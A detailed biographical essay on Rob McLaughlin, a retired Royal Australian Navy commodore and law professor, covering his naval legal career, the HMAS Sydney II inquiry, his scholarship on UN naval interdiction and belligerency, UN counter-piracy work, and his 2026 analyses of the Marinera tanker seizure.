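# Rob McLaughlin: from Royal Australian Navy legal officer to professor of military law

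## Naval service as a seaman officer and a lawyer

Rob McLaughlin is an Australian professor of international law and a retired Commodore of the Royal Australian Navy. He works at the University of Wollongong and writes mainly about the law of the sea, policing at sea and the rules of naval warfare. Before he became an academic, he served in the navy for several decades as a seaman officer and a legal officer. He has also run the United Nations' maritime crime programme.

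McLaughlin practised the law he now teaches, which is uncommon. James Kraska of the US Naval War College, a co-author of McLaughlin's, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025) that very few lawyers in the United States or its allies know the law of naval warfare well, because it combines four overlapping bodies of law and relies heavily on custom. According to McLaughlin's profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, his interest in practical operational questions comes from his years in the Navy.

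### What naval lawyers do, and the law they use

Much of a naval legal officer's work would be familiar to any lawyer. In a history of the Navy's reserve legal panel in New South Wales, Renwick, a reserve naval lawyer, wrote that its members included judges, prosecutors, defending officers, counsel for boards of inquiry, and advisers on criminal, administrative and international law. Their clients ranged from sailors to Chiefs of the Defence Force.

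Other work arises only in armed forces, where lawyers advise the commanders who make the decisions. When a commander plans an attack, a lawyer advises whether the target is lawful. Before a boarding party crosses to another ship, someone has to know what legal authority it has to board in those waters. Lawyers also help to write and interpret rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may use violence and how much. These can be stricter than the law because governments also have political reasons for restraint.

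The answers depend first on whether there is a war. In peacetime the main text is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which divides the sea into zones and sets out the rights of ships in each. The territorial sea is the zone closest to land. It extends up to 12 nautical miles from a state's baselines (roughly, its low-water line), and the state is sovereign over it. Foreign ships may still cross it under the right of innocent passage, as long as they do nothing against the coastal state's peace, good order or security. On the high seas a ship is chiefly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the state whose nationality it has, and another country's navy normally needs that state's consent before boarding. A patrol boat may therefore have quite different powers over a suspected smuggler inside the territorial sea than on the high seas.

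In war, the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties may fight. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994) is a convenient statement of its naval rules. The manual is not a treaty, but naval lawyers often cite it. Under the manual, forces may attack only military objectives, which are things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Those planning an attack must do what is feasible to check the target, and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct advantage.

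States at war also gain powers over shipping that no navy has in peacetime. Outside neutral waters, their warships may stop and search a merchant vessel on reasonable suspicion that it is liable to capture, even if its flag state objects. The peacetime maritime zones still partly apply. States at war may not fight in a neutral country's territorial sea, although that country may let their warships pass through.

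In *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, an article on the rules for fighting at sea, McLaughlin (2025) explained that a commander on land has to ask whether a person is a combatant or a civilian, while a commander at sea asks what kind of vessel is in view. The people aboard take their status from the ship. On this reading, the civilian crew of a naval supply vessel may be attacked along with it and do not count as collateral damage. McLaughlin acknowledged another view, that the test of excessive harm formally applies to such a crew but the military gain will usually outweigh their deaths. On either view, it is very important to identify the ship correctly.

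### The service record

Charles Sturt University's *Rob McLaughlin*, a profile from one of the universities where he holds an adjunct post, is the fullest account of his service. The Australian Naval Institute's *2019 Goldrick Seminar* (2019), the programme of a conference in Canberra, has almost the same wording, so the two are better treated as one source.

McLaughlin served as a seaman officer in surface ships and submarines. Seaman officers navigate the ship and direct it in combat, and Just Security's *Rob McLaughlin* uses the more modern term, warfare officer. He deployed to East Timor and Iraq and on maritime border protection operations. His entry in the 2019 programme gives no ship names or naval dates, unlike those of other officers, which name the ships they served in and the years they commanded them. He later led a podcast panel for the Naval Studies Group in Canberra on how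 the Navy planned its part in INTERFET, the Australian-led force that went to East Timor in 1999, but the programme notes do not connect him with that planning.

He held four senior legal posts. As Fleet Legal Officer, he advised the admiral who commanded the Navy's ships, and as Director of the Naval Legal Service, he headed the Navy's lawyers. As Director of Operations and International Law, he worked in the Department of Defence on the law governing operations by all three services. Staff from that directorate also teach. An army major from the directorate gave the session on the law of armed conflict in an Australian Civil-Military Centre course that included the protection of civilians at sea (ACMC, 2025). McLaughlin's profiles do not describe the fourth post, Strategic Legal Adviser, but the title suggests that he gave advice at headquarters level, above any single ship or task group.

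The career of another officer qualified in both warfare and law gives some idea of what such jobs involve. According to a Law Society of NSW biography (2025), Captain Ian Campbell was senior legal adviser to the fleet commander, advised a joint headquarters on combat operations in Iraq, and then advised the command that oversees security in Australian waters. In that job he played a key role in amending the part of the Defence Act under which the armed forces can assist civil authorities at home. McLaughlin did not necessarily do the same tasks, but the range of his work was probably similar, from overseas wars to smuggling and legislation.

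McLaughlin also served in the reserve as an Assistant Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. The Inspector-General's office is outside the ordinary chain of command and examines deaths in service and failures of military justice. One of its public inquiries examined the crash of an army MRH-90 Taipan helicopter near Lindeman Island, Queensland, in July 2023. The Inspector-General Australian Defence Force's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2024) lists a colonel, a major and a flight lieutenant as counsel assisting, with other uniformed lawyers representing individual officers. McLaughlin does not appear in the transcript's list of counsel.

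McLaughlin has honours degrees in arts and in law, three master's degrees (MA, LLM and MPhil) and a doctorate from Cambridge. He studied history, law and international relations. Charles Sturt University does not name the other institutions or give the years.

McLaughlin's published profiles don't give the year he joined the Navy, the year he moved across to law, or the dates of the four posts and his deployments. A colleague's publication list, the University of New England's *Professor Cameron Moore*, lists him as Commander McLaughlin on a joint article of 2008 and as Captain McLaughlin on its successor of 2009, the year he also published a book on UN naval peace operations. Captain is one rank above Commander and one below Commodore, so he presumably became a Commodore in 2009 or later. His full-time service had probably ended by 2012, when the UN job began.

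### Counsel assisting the HMAS Sydney II inquiry

The Conversation lists McLaughlin as "a Counsel Assisting" the commission of inquiry into the loss of HMAS Sydney II, a role that Charles Sturt University leaves out. The cruiser sank with all 645 of her crew on 19 November 1941, after a battle off Western Australia with the German raider Kormoran, a merchant ship with hidden guns. More than 300 Germans survived. Rumours grew for decades because there was no Australian witness and no report from a board of inquiry at the time. Before the commission, an Australian parliamentary committee held an inquiry in the 1990s and noted suspicions of a cover-up.

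Searchers found both wrecks in March 2008, and the government appointed a retired judge, Terence Cole, to investigate. According to the Department of Defence's *Commission Of Inquiry Into The Loss Of HMAS Sydney* (2008), he was to report on the circumstances of the ship's loss, the deaths that followed and "related subsequent events". That last phrase let him look into the alleged cover-ups as well as the battle.

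The commission opened on 30 May 2008 and promptly adjourned for research. It had far broader powers than earlier inquiries because it could summon witnesses and have counsel cross-examine them on oath. The Western Australian Museum's *The Cole Inquiry* records 77 witnesses over 36 days and a three-volume report in July 2009. Lawyers Weekly's *Cole inquiry solves Sydney mystery* gives the report's length as 1,350 pages and the number of archival records reviewed as almost 31,000. According to Baird Maritime's *Australia*, defence scientists and naval architects reconstructed the damage.

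Counsel assisting work for the inquiry itself and represent no party before it. A paper in Hearsay, the journal of the Queensland bar, quotes an old description of them as standing in the shoes of the Attorney-General on behalf of the public interest. They gather evidence, decide with the commissioner which witnesses to call, and question them. The questioning in this case was severe. Australian Defence Magazine's *Defence Business* (2010) described theorists whose cases failed under well-informed questioning, one of whom would not accept that the wreck was the Sydney. McLaughlin was one of several lawyers. The Labor politician Mark Dreyfus named Jack Rush QC, a Commander in the naval reserve, as counsel assisting the same inquiry. McLaughlin's profile gives only his title, so it does not show which questions or findings, if any, were his.

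Cole accepted nearly all of the German account. Photographs of the wrecks matched the survivors' descriptions, except on the torpedoes Sydney fired. He thought about 70 per cent of Sydney's crew were casualties by the time the firing stopped, and that the rest died when she sank, because shells and fire had ruined the boats and floats. Her captain, Joseph Burnett, had judged the German ship to be innocent even though she was not on Sydney's plot of expected shipping. He did not send his crew to action stations, and he came so close that he gave up every advantage he had.

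Cole blamed the loss on Burnett's decision but declined to call him negligent. The historian Tom Frame thinks even that verdict is mistaken. In The Strategist's *HMAS Sydney’s unknown sailor identified, but mysteries remain* (2021), Frame suggested that Burnett believed he had caught the raider's lightly armed supply ship, perhaps with Allied prisoners aboard, and was closing in to board her. This would explain the approach, but it is guesswork, since Burnett left no account.

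The inquiry also had to answer a legal question. Some people could not believe that a competent captain would come so near a raider unless the Germans had tricked him unlawfully, perhaps by pretending to surrender or faking a medical emergency. If they had, the German survivors had a motive to lie, because they might have been charged with war crimes.

Disguise in itself was lawful. *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*, from the Naval History and Heritage Command, gives the old rule that a warship had to hoist her true colours before firing the first shot. A 1914 newspaper held by the National Library of New Zealand quotes the jurist Lassa Oppenheim as saying that a warship could fly a neutral or enemy flag to chase, to escape or to draw an opponent into action, but had to show her own immediately before attacking. The San Remo Manual keeps this rule and also bans perfidy,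 which means inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection with the intention of betraying it. Opening fire while feigning surrender or distress is a clear example.

The Kormoran was posing as the Dutch freighter Straat Malakka and flew a Dutch flag. When Burnett demanded the freighter's secret recognition signal, the German captain, Theodor Detmers, did not know it. He had the Dutch flag lowered and the German ensign raised, which Cole said took 8 to 15 seconds, and then ordered his crew to uncover the guns and fire. Cole found that the ensign was flying before the first shot and dismissed the allegations of illegal deceit, along with the other theories.

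This part of the finding rests on German testimony, because photographs of a wreck cannot show which flag was flying. Indirect evidence supports that testimony. The Australians who interrogated the survivors in 1941 independently concluded that they were telling the truth, and the wrecks later matched their account on the points that could be checked.

The rule gave Sydney very little protection. It required a ship to lower its false flag before firing but set no minimum warning. Detmers had drilled his gunners to uncover their weapons and open fire in six seconds, so even a crew that saw the Dutch flag come down had perhaps twenty seconds to react, at a range of about a kilometre. The San Remo Manual is stricter on military aircraft, forbidding them to feign civilian status at any time. For ships, *The law of perfidy and ruses of war at sea*, a recent journal article from the University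 of Wollongong, describes the boundary between perfidy and lawful ruses as often unclear and made more so by new technology.

Opinio Juris' *The Use of False Acoustic Signatures by Submarines* (2025) discusses warships that fire missiles from beyond the horizon, where the target cannot see a hoisted ensign, and submarines that imitate the sound of another vessel. Lawyers in 1941 did not have to decide whether such a submarine must return to its own sound before it launches a torpedo.

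## The 2009 book on UN naval peace operations

In *United Nations Naval Peace Operations in the Territorial Sea* (2009), McLaughlin asked when a force acting for the UN may operate, stop ships or use force in a coastal state's territorial sea. The question matters for embargoes, which depend heavily on navies because more than 90 per cent of world trade goes by sea. A warship with the Security Council's authority can stop a suspect freighter on the high seas without much legal difficulty. Stopping it in the last twelve miles to port is legally harder, because the freighter is then in the territorial sea, where foreign warships have few rights.

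The Dutch law publisher Martinus Nijhoff released the 260-page book in October 2009. McLaughlin was still serving, and the publisher listed him as a legal officer in the Royal Australian Navy.

He had been working on the question since at least 2001. His article *United Nations Mandated Naval Interdiction Operations in the Territorial Sea?* (2002) covers several of the operations later discussed in the book. Part of his evidence came from interviews with Robin Warner in June 2001 and with a New Zealand naval officer aboard HMAS Wollongong that August. He also used Warner's conference paper on East Timor. He received his Cambridge doctorate in 2005, and the book may well have grown out of his thesis, but the publisher does not describe it that way.

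### Where authority comes from

McLaughlin began with the idea that authority is built from power and legitimation. Roughly, a navy has power if its ships can find a freighter and board it, and legitimation if it has a legal basis that other states accept. McLaughlin gave each a chapter before turning to particular kinds of operation.

In practice a force can have one without the other. Frostad (2017), in *United Nations Authorized Embargos and Maritime Interdiction*, described the arms embargo that the Security Council imposed on Somalia in 1992. It had little effect because the Council did not authorise anyone to enforce it at sea until 2014. In August 1990, the Council banned trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait but did not initially provide for naval enforcement. Warships were available in the Persian Gulf, and lawyers argued over whether Kuwait's right to call for help in self-defence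 already allowed them to stop merchant ships. The Council settled the practical question with a second resolution 19 days after the ban.

The legal grounds come mainly from the UN Charter and UNCLOS. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council can respond to a threat to peace with provisional measures (Article 40), economic and other measures short of armed force (Article 41), or military action, including blockade (Article 42). UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and their Charter obligations prevail over their other treaties, so the Council can override the ordinary rules of passage.

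It often does not make clear whether it has done so. The Charter does not mention the territorial sea, and UNCLOS contains almost nothing about UN forces. Gianmatteo Breda, an Italian naval commander who reviewed the book in 2010, thought its greatest value was McLaughlin's analysis of the weaknesses in this combined system.

Peacekeeping adds another difficulty because it traditionally rests on the consent of the state concerned. In the 2002 article, McLaughlin was persuaded by the scholar Nigel White's argument that the UN force in the Congo in the 1960s was best understood as enforcing provisional measures under Article 40. He acknowledged that others disagreed, including the German jurist Jochen Frowein, who based all UN uses of force on Article 42.

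### Innocent passage

Without a mandate or the coastal state's consent, a foreign warship in the territorial sea normally has only the right of innocent passage. Passage has to be continuous and quick, and a ship may stop only as part of ordinary navigation, in an emergency or to help others in distress. The right is therefore of little use to a frigate on embargo duty that needs to wait off a port for oil tankers. Under Article 19 of UNCLOS, passage also stops being innocent if the ship threatens or uses force against the coastal state, or launches aircraft.

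McLaughlin cited two American lawyers, John Astley and Michael Schmitt, who argued that a passing warship may launch a helicopter to help a vessel in distress if it knows the vessel's position, but needs the coastal state's permission if it has to search for the vessel.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the list of forbidden activities in Article 19 is complete. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared in 1989 that it was, while Malcolm Shaw's textbook on international law treats the listed activities as examples. A complete list favours navies because coastal states cannot add new grounds for objecting to a warship. It would still not help a UN force very much, because even a generous reading of the right to pass through a coastal state's waters does not include a right to board other ships there.

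The freighter has a right of innocent passage too, and this can restrict even the coastal state. Frostad examined this problem in the arms embargo the Council placed on Libya in February 2011. States could inspect Libya-bound cargo "in their territory", but only consistently with the law of the sea. It was unclear whether a neighbouring state could stop a ship merely crossing its territorial sea with weapons aboard. The customs rule in Article 19 concerns loading and unloading goods, and this ship would be doing neither. However, UNCLOS uses "should not" for a coastal state's exercise of criminal jurisdiction aboard passing ships, and "shall not" elsewhere. Frostad suggested that coastal states therefore keep the power to act, and that a binding embargo might oblige them to use it.

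### Enforcing an embargo up to the coast

McLaughlin distinguished UN interdiction from wartime blockade. A belligerent blockade closes an enemy's coast under the law of naval warfare, while a UN force enforces an embargo under the authority of the Security Council. He noted that boarding officers have much the same powers in both cases. But a UN force has only the powers the Council gives it, so the wording of each resolution matters a great deal.

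The Council first gave a navy such powers in April 1966, after the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia had declared independence from Britain. Rhodesia had no coast, and its oil came through Beira, a port in Portuguese-ruled Mozambique. The Council authorised Britain to stop tankers bound for Beira if it reasonably believed that their oil was for Rhodesia, and to use force if necessary. It also authorised Britain to arrest one named ship, the Joanna V, when she left Beira if she had unloaded her oil there.

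The Council did not state which article of the Charter it was using. McLaughlin set out the argument that it acted under Article 41, the article on economic measures. Frostad disagreed and sided with Frowein, who thought that an express permission to use force had to come under Article 42. McLaughlin had cited Frowein on this point in 2002, adding that Frowein himself thought most lawyers disagreed. Frostad's reading fits the text better, since Article 41 covers only measures "not involving the use of armed force". The British captains off Beira could act in the same way on either reading. The choice matters more when the Council orders an embargo without mentioning force, because a broad view of Article 41 might let navies enforce it anyway.

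The standard wording came from Resolution 665 on the Iraq embargo. In it, the Council called on states with ships in the area to halt all traffic in and out, inspect cargoes and check destinations, using measures "commensurate to the specific circumstances". By mid-November 1990, almost 150 warships were in and around the Gulf. They had intercepted 3,630 merchant vessels but boarded only 417 and diverted 16.

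The embargo on Yugoslavia, which McLaughlin examined in both the article and the book, is the clearest case of enforcement inside a territorial sea. The Council banned arms deliveries in September 1991. In May 1992, with war under way in Bosnia, it banned nearly all trade with Serbia and Montenegro, which then made up the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. The trade ban exempted goods passing through the country, so traders could use false paperwork to evade it. That November the Council tightened the rules on transit goods and, in Resolution 787, let navies halt and inspect ships, using the same wording it had used for Iraq.

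Resolution 787 did not mention the territorial sea, so it was debatable whether a warship could follow a freighter into Yugoslav waters. In April 1993 the Council adopted Resolution 820, which barred commercial ships from entering those waters, except in an emergency or with case-by-case permission, and confirmed that navies could enforce the sanctions there. Citing McLaughlin's book, Frostad concluded that the ban applied even to ships just passing through and so suspended innocent passage.

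The patrolling navies needed no further consent. Yugoslavia had not given any, and the flag states of the merchant ships were bound, as UN members, to accept the Council's decisions. Yugoslavia's membership was in dispute at the time, but McLaughlin pointed out that some scholars thought non-members were bound as well, although they gave different reasons.

The boarding procedure was essentially the one the navies had used against Iraq. A warship would first radio the freighter to ask about its cargo and ports. If the answers were unsatisfactory, a team would go aboard to check the papers and the holds. The navies could turn away a ship carrying banned goods or send it to a port for a fuller inspection. If the master refused to stop, the warship could use force, but only as much as the situation required. The boarding party could not treat the crew as enemies, as it might have in a war. NATO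 and the Western European Union, a smaller European defence alliance, ended the patrol in 1996 after the peace settlement in Bosnia.

Since then, the Council has not always gone as far. Under its 2009 resolution on North Korea, a navy could inspect a suspect ship on the high seas only if the flag state agreed. A flag state that refused was supposed to send the ship to a convenient port for inspection, but if it did not, no other state had the right to board by force. From 2006, the UN force off Lebanon could help keep out smuggled arms only at the Lebanese government's request.

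### East Timor and the waters of third states

In East Timor, where McLaughlin deployed, the UN went further and governed the territory. The Australian-led force arrived in September 1999, after militias attacked the population over a vote for independence from Indonesia. Indonesia's jurisdiction ended on 25 October, and a UN transitional administration took over. According to *A Settlement to the Timor Sea Dispute?*, it governed in consultation with the Timorese until independence on 20 May 2002.

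McLaughlin gave a chapter to the status of the territorial sea under such an administration. A sovereign normally makes the customs and fishing rules, decides which foreign warships may stay, and consents to patrols. The UN was not the sovereign of East Timor, but it did act for the territory abroad. In February 2000 it exchanged notes with Australia to keep an existing treaty on seabed oil and gas in force, with effect from the day Indonesian jurisdiction ended. If the UN held the full powers of a coastal state, it could license patrols as any government could, but if it held only the powers the Security Council had given it, lawyers would have to find each one in the mandate. The limits of these waters were also somewhat uncertain, because East Timor had not yet settled its maritime boundaries.

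The force of 1999 had needed access to Indonesian waters as well. As an archipelagic state, Indonesia has sovereignty over the waters between its islands as well as its territorial sea. McLaughlin called Indonesia the "third party" here, and the last chapter of his book is about the territorial seas of third-party states. The Council had authorised the force, at Indonesia's request, to take "all necessary measures" to restore security in East Timor, but had not mentioned Indonesian waters. Indonesia and the force's leaders settled the details of access in an exchange of notes.

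In the 2002 article, McLaughlin argued that the right of access was already inherent in the Council's resolution, and that these notes only confirmed it and filled in the details. If access had depended on the notes, Indonesia could have ended it by withdrawing from them. On McLaughlin's reading, the ships could have kept supplying the troops ashore even after such a withdrawal.

The argument is plausible, because a force must be able to reach an island to restore order on it. The Yugoslav case counts somewhat against it, because there the Council named the territorial sea when it wanted navies to go in. A cautious lawyer might say it would have named Indonesian waters too if it had meant to include them. But in Resolution 820 the Council "reaffirmed" the navies' authority, which suggests it thought they already had it. The East Timor operation did not really test McLaughlin's view, since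 Indonesia had asked for the force and promised to cooperate with it.

McLaughlin ended the book with a proposal for regulating authority in the waters of third states. The publisher called his approach "conceptually and operationally sensitive". Breda described it as an attempt at a much-needed model for legal order in the territorial sea, and "a courageous task indeed". Joanna Mossop, a law lecturer in Wellington, praised McLaughlin's careful account of alternative views. The two reviewers' remarks come from extracts the publisher chose for its own page, so they are weak evidence of what the reviewers thought overall. Frostad's use of the book eight years after it appeared is better evidence of its value. He relied on it for the history of UN embargoes, though he rejected the Article 41 argument about Beira. *Maritime interception and the law of naval operations* (2016), an Amsterdam doctoral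 thesis, instead deals mainly with the interception of ships outside any state's sovereign waters.

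## Academic posts and work on maritime security and armed conflict

McLaughlin went from the Navy to the College of Law at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. According to Policy Forum's *Robert McLaughlin*, a profile from his ANU years, he also developed and taught courses with the Red Cross and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). From 2012 to 2014 he was the first head of UNODC's maritime crime programme. The profiles give no dates for his ANU post, so he may have held it both before and after his time at the UN.

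He later became Professor of Military and Security Law at UNSW Canberra, the university campus at the Australian Defence Force Academy. *Professor Robert McLaughlin*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also lists him as director of the Australian Centre for the Study of Armed Conflict and Society.

The University of Wollongong's staff page gives two starting dates, 3 June 2019 and 2022, for McLaughlin's chair at the Australian National Centre for Ocean Resources and Security. He probably held two jobs at once for a while, since his byline on *Whither Recognition of Belligerency?*, a Lieber Institute article from September 2020, names both UNSW Canberra and the Wollongong centre. The staff page lists the 2022 date under university appointments, so it may be when Wollongong became his main employer.

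He is also an honorary professor at ANU and, according to Just Security's profile, a non-resident fellow at the Stockton Centre, the US Naval War College's international law centre.

### The UN maritime crime programme

The UN programme grew out of the response to Somali piracy. Navies began patrolling the Indian Ocean after attacks rose sharply in 2007 and 2008, but they often had to release the suspects they caught because nobody had arranged to try them. UNODC's *Indian Ocean Division* describes the system it helped build. A state in the region first makes sure it has a law against piracy, then signs a transfer agreement with the navies. When a warship catches suspects, its crew secures the evidence and asks that state to take the case. The state can refuse, but if it accepts, UNODC supports the trial, for example by supplying interpreters.

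Convicted pirates could serve their sentences in Somalia, in prisons that UNODC supported. For a transfer, the United Nations (2013) required that the prosecuting state, the arresting state and the prisoner all agree, and that the prisoner be over 18 and have no appeals left.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the situation with respect to piracy* (2014) gives the results up to October of that year. Kenya had prosecuted 160 suspects and Seychelles 133, and Mauritius had 12 on trial. Ninety-six convicted pirates had gone back to Somalia. In April 2014 a 500-bed prison built by the programme opened in Garoowe, in the northern region of Puntland. Al-Shabaab fighters had attacked another UNODC-supported prison in November 2013, killing its deputy commander and a guard. In April 2014 two UNODC experts who were tracing pirates' money died in an attack at a Somali airport.

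Somali pirates attacked 237 ships in 2011, 75 in 2012 and about 20 in 2013. The trials probably helped, but the Secretary-General also credited naval patrols, armed guards and better precautions by merchant crews. The largest fall came in 2012, the year McLaughlin started, so he can't have contributed much to it.

Much of the system also existed before his appointment. UNODC (2012) described a Counter-Piracy Programme that already worked with police, courts and prisons, mostly in Kenya, Mauritius and Seychelles. In April 2013 UNODC told member states that it intended to absorb this programme into a broader Maritime Crime Programme.

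The best evidence of McLaughlin's own part is UNODC's *Invitation to contribute to the 2013 report of the United Nations Secretary-General*. He drafted the paper in Vienna with Alan Cole, who worked on East Africa and the Indian Ocean. McLaughlin signed it with the initials of both programmes. He presumably took over the piracy work in 2012 and became "inaugural" head when UNODC enlarged it.

The paper is mainly about plans and budgets, including $2 million to train 136 judges, prosecutors, police and prison staff over two years, and $7 million for a joint project to train and equip a Somali maritime police force. The programme was due to start work in West Africa that October with a workshop on the Gulf of Guinea. McLaughlin and Cole also reported that talks among Somali officials had led to the rediscovery of a 1989 law, which brought Somalia's excessive claim to an offshore economic zone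 into line with UNCLOS. McLaughlin published a journal article on Somalia's maritime zones in 2015.

### The grounds for boarding a foreign ship

The extent of a country's zones helps determine who may board a ship there. McLaughlin's *Authorizations for maritime law enforcement operations* (2017) describes five legal grounds that navies and coastguards regularly use. Citations differ on the year because the *International Review of the Red Cross* put the article online in August 2017, in an issue dated August 2016.

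The first ground is the consent of the flag state. In June 2002, for example, Cambodia sent France a diplomatic note allowing it to intercept and inspect the Winner, a Cambodian-flagged ship, and to take legal action against the ship. A captain's consent permits much less. McLaughlin quoted US naval doctrine that a captain may invite a boarding party aboard, but that the invitation gives the party no power to enforce the law and can be withdrawn by the captain.

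States can also agree on boardings in advance. Under a 2005 agreement on weapons of mass destruction, the United States and Croatia must each answer the other's boarding requests within four hours. McLaughlin counted eleven such American agreements with flag states.

A coastal state's powers weaken with distance from land. It can enforce its customs laws in the territorial sea and in the contiguous zone just beyond it. In the exclusive economic zone, which can reach 200 nautical miles, its powers mainly concern fish and other resources. Guinea arrested the tanker Saiga for breaking customs law in its economic zone. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled that Guinea could not apply customs law that far out, so the pursuit, arrest and prosecution were invalid.

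The fourth ground is a Security Council resolution, the subject of much of his 2009 book.

The last is the right of visit in Article 110 of UNCLOS. Outside any territorial sea, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship without asking permission if it reasonably suspects piracy, slave trading or certain illegal broadcasting, or that the ship has no nationality. The United States has relied heavily on the rule on nationality. Drug smugglers in semi-submersible craft used to sink them when a patrol approached, which destroyed the evidence and endangered the boarding party. Congress therefore made it a crime to operate such a craft without nationality, so prosecutors no longer needed the drugs as evidence.

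McLaughlin pointed out that some states patrolling off Somalia could lawfully board ships and detain pirates, but had no law under which to prosecute them unless the ship, a victim or a suspect had a connection with that state. Otherwise, they had to release the suspects or hand them to another country. The UN programme helped to address this problem.

### Recognition of belligerency

All five grounds apply to peacetime policing. The right to search neutral ships for war cargo, or to blockade a coast, exists only in war, and whether a civil war counted as one once depended on recognition of belligerency. In *Recognition of Belligerency and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Oxford University Press, 2020), McLaughlin traced the history of this doctrine and examined whether governments could still use it.

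In his summary for the Lieber Institute, he described three levels of internal conflict under the older law. Rebellion was a matter for the state's own criminal law. Insurgency was mainly a political label, although it allowed other countries to avoid treating rebels at sea as pirates. Belligerency was a legal status. Once states recognised it, the government and the rebels had to apply the laws of war to each other and treat captured fighters as prisoners of war. Both could blockade ports, and neutral shipping had to respect the blockades.

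The threshold was high. British government lawyers set out a typical test in 1957. The fighting had to be general rather than local, and the rebels had to govern a substantial part of the country. They also had to fight by the rules of war under a responsible command. Outside states needed a practical reason to take a position.

McLaughlin argued that the doctrine of recognition of belligerency survived into the twentieth century. Many scholars think it faded away after peaking in the American Civil War. His best evidence is the trouble governments took to avoid such recognition. In the Spanish Civil War, it was Franco's main demand of other states, and the Republican government tried hard to stop him getting it. In 1956 Britain did not want to recognise the Chinese Communists as belligerents, partly because British merchant ships would then have had to respect blockades by both Chinese sides.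 During the Algerian war, France stopped foreign ships that it suspected of supplying the rebels but kept its legal grounds vague. Claiming a wartime right of search would have implied that the rebels were belligerents and that captured fighters were prisoners of war.

This shows that officials still took the doctrine seriously long after 1865. It is weaker evidence that states would use the doctrine now, since they decided against recognition in all three cases. McLaughlin accepted that the UN Charter and the treaties made since 1949 have narrowed the doctrine but denied that they have abolished it.

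McLaughlin thought recognising rebels as belligerents could settle some current disputes. Lawyers disagree about which members of a rebel group an army may attack. Under recognition, the group's cooks and clerks would be targets, just as a state army's are. Foreign governments could support recognised rebels openly, but would become parties to the war by doing so. He tentatively suggested that Libya and Syria might qualify. However, a government fighting rebels has little reason to recognise them, because it could no longer punish captured fighters merely for taking up arms.

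### The Marinera

From December 2025, McLaughlin applied both kinds of law to current events in articles for Just Security, an American website on law and national security. Its *U.S. Strikes / Venezuela* lists two from that month, one on the US seizure of the tanker Skipper and one, written with the American lawyer Michael Schmitt, on President Trump's announced blockade of Venezuela.

On 7 January 2026, US forces seized the tanker Marinera about 190 miles south of Iceland after chasing it for more than two weeks. The ship, formerly the Bella 1, had been under US sanctions since 2024. It had flown the flag of Guyana, which had removed the ship from its register. According to RFE/RL's *US Seizure Of Russian Tanker Puts Shadow Fleet On Notice*, the Americans had first tried to board the ship as it approached Venezuelan waters, and its crew later painted a Russian flag on the hull. Russia announced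 that it had registered the ship and asked the United States to stop the pursuit.

In *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding* (2026), Rob McLaughlin and Conor McLaughlin, a research assistant at the Wollongong centre, began with the right of visit. Russia had not consented to a boarding, so the American case depended on the ship having no nationality, which could be argued in two ways.

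One argument was that the Russian registration was invalid. UNCLOS forbids a ship to change flag during a voyage unless it really changes owner or registry, and it requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag state. But the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has held that other states cannot refuse to recognise a flag because the link seems weak. Russia said it had followed its own registration rules, and the authors thought that was probably enough to make the registration valid.

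The other argument was that the ship had two flags. Under Article 92, a ship that sails under the flags of two states, "using them according to convenience", can claim neither. The United States had not said that the Marinera was still on any other country's register. The authors therefore found the lawfulness of the seizure "difficult to sustain". They acknowledged that the United States might have unpublished information or a private understanding with Russia. They also took Britain's help with the operation as a sign that there might be some legal basis, because Britain had recently stopped sharing intelligence for US strikes on suspected drug boats.

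Other experts disagreed, including Pierre Thévenin, who argued in Meduza's *A new precedent* (2026) that a ship that changes its flag at sea counts as stateless. McLaughlin applied the two-flag rule to a ship with two registrations at the same time, while Thévenin apparently applied it to a switch as well. Thévenin's reading leaves little room for a real change of registry in mid-voyage, which the same article of UNCLOS allows, though a flag painted on during a chase does look like one of convenience.

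The Maritime Executive's *What Does UNCLOS Say About the U.S. Boarding of Bella 1?* offers another argument for the American side. Any state could treat the ship as stateless until it changed flag, so if the chase began before then, the United States might be entitled to ignore the new registration. The article relies on the rules of hot pursuit, which fit the facts badly because a hot pursuit has to begin in the pursuing state's own maritime zones, and this one began near Venezuela.

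The US government denied that it was at war with Venezuela and called its capture of President Maduro on 3 January 2026 law enforcement. In *The Law of Naval Warfare and the U.S. Capture* (Just Security, 2026), McLaughlin and his co-authors replied that, under the law of war, an armed conflict exists if the facts show one, whatever governments call it.

A state at war can capture any enemy merchant ship outside neutral waters, but the Marinera flew a Russian flag and there was no sign that Venezuela controlled her. That made her neutral, and a navy needs a specific reason to capture a neutral ship. She was empty and not bound for Venezuela, so she was not carrying contraband, which means war goods bound for the enemy. She had not broken a blockade either, because the United States had never given formal notice of one and was stopping only some of the traffic.

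The authors said that the ship's refusal to stop did not justify capture without reasonable suspicion of contraband or blockade-running. This is the weakest step in their argument. The US Navy manual they quoted lists avoiding a search as a separate ground for capture, and the San Remo rule they cited covers when a navy may attack, rather than capture, a neutral ship. They could have replied that the ship first refused in December, before the date from which they were sure there was a war.

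They concluded that the capture was probably unlawful and that Britain shared responsibility for it. If the United States had relied on the law of war, it would also have had to take the ship before a prize court, which decides whether a captor may keep a vessel. The United States was stopping foreign ships while denying that it was at war, as France had done over Algeria.

### The Strait of Hormuz

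There was no such doubt about which law applied in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. By mid-March 2026, as many as 16 civilian ships had been hit near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Just Security. McLaughlin co-wrote Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* (2026), which explained when such attacks are lawful.

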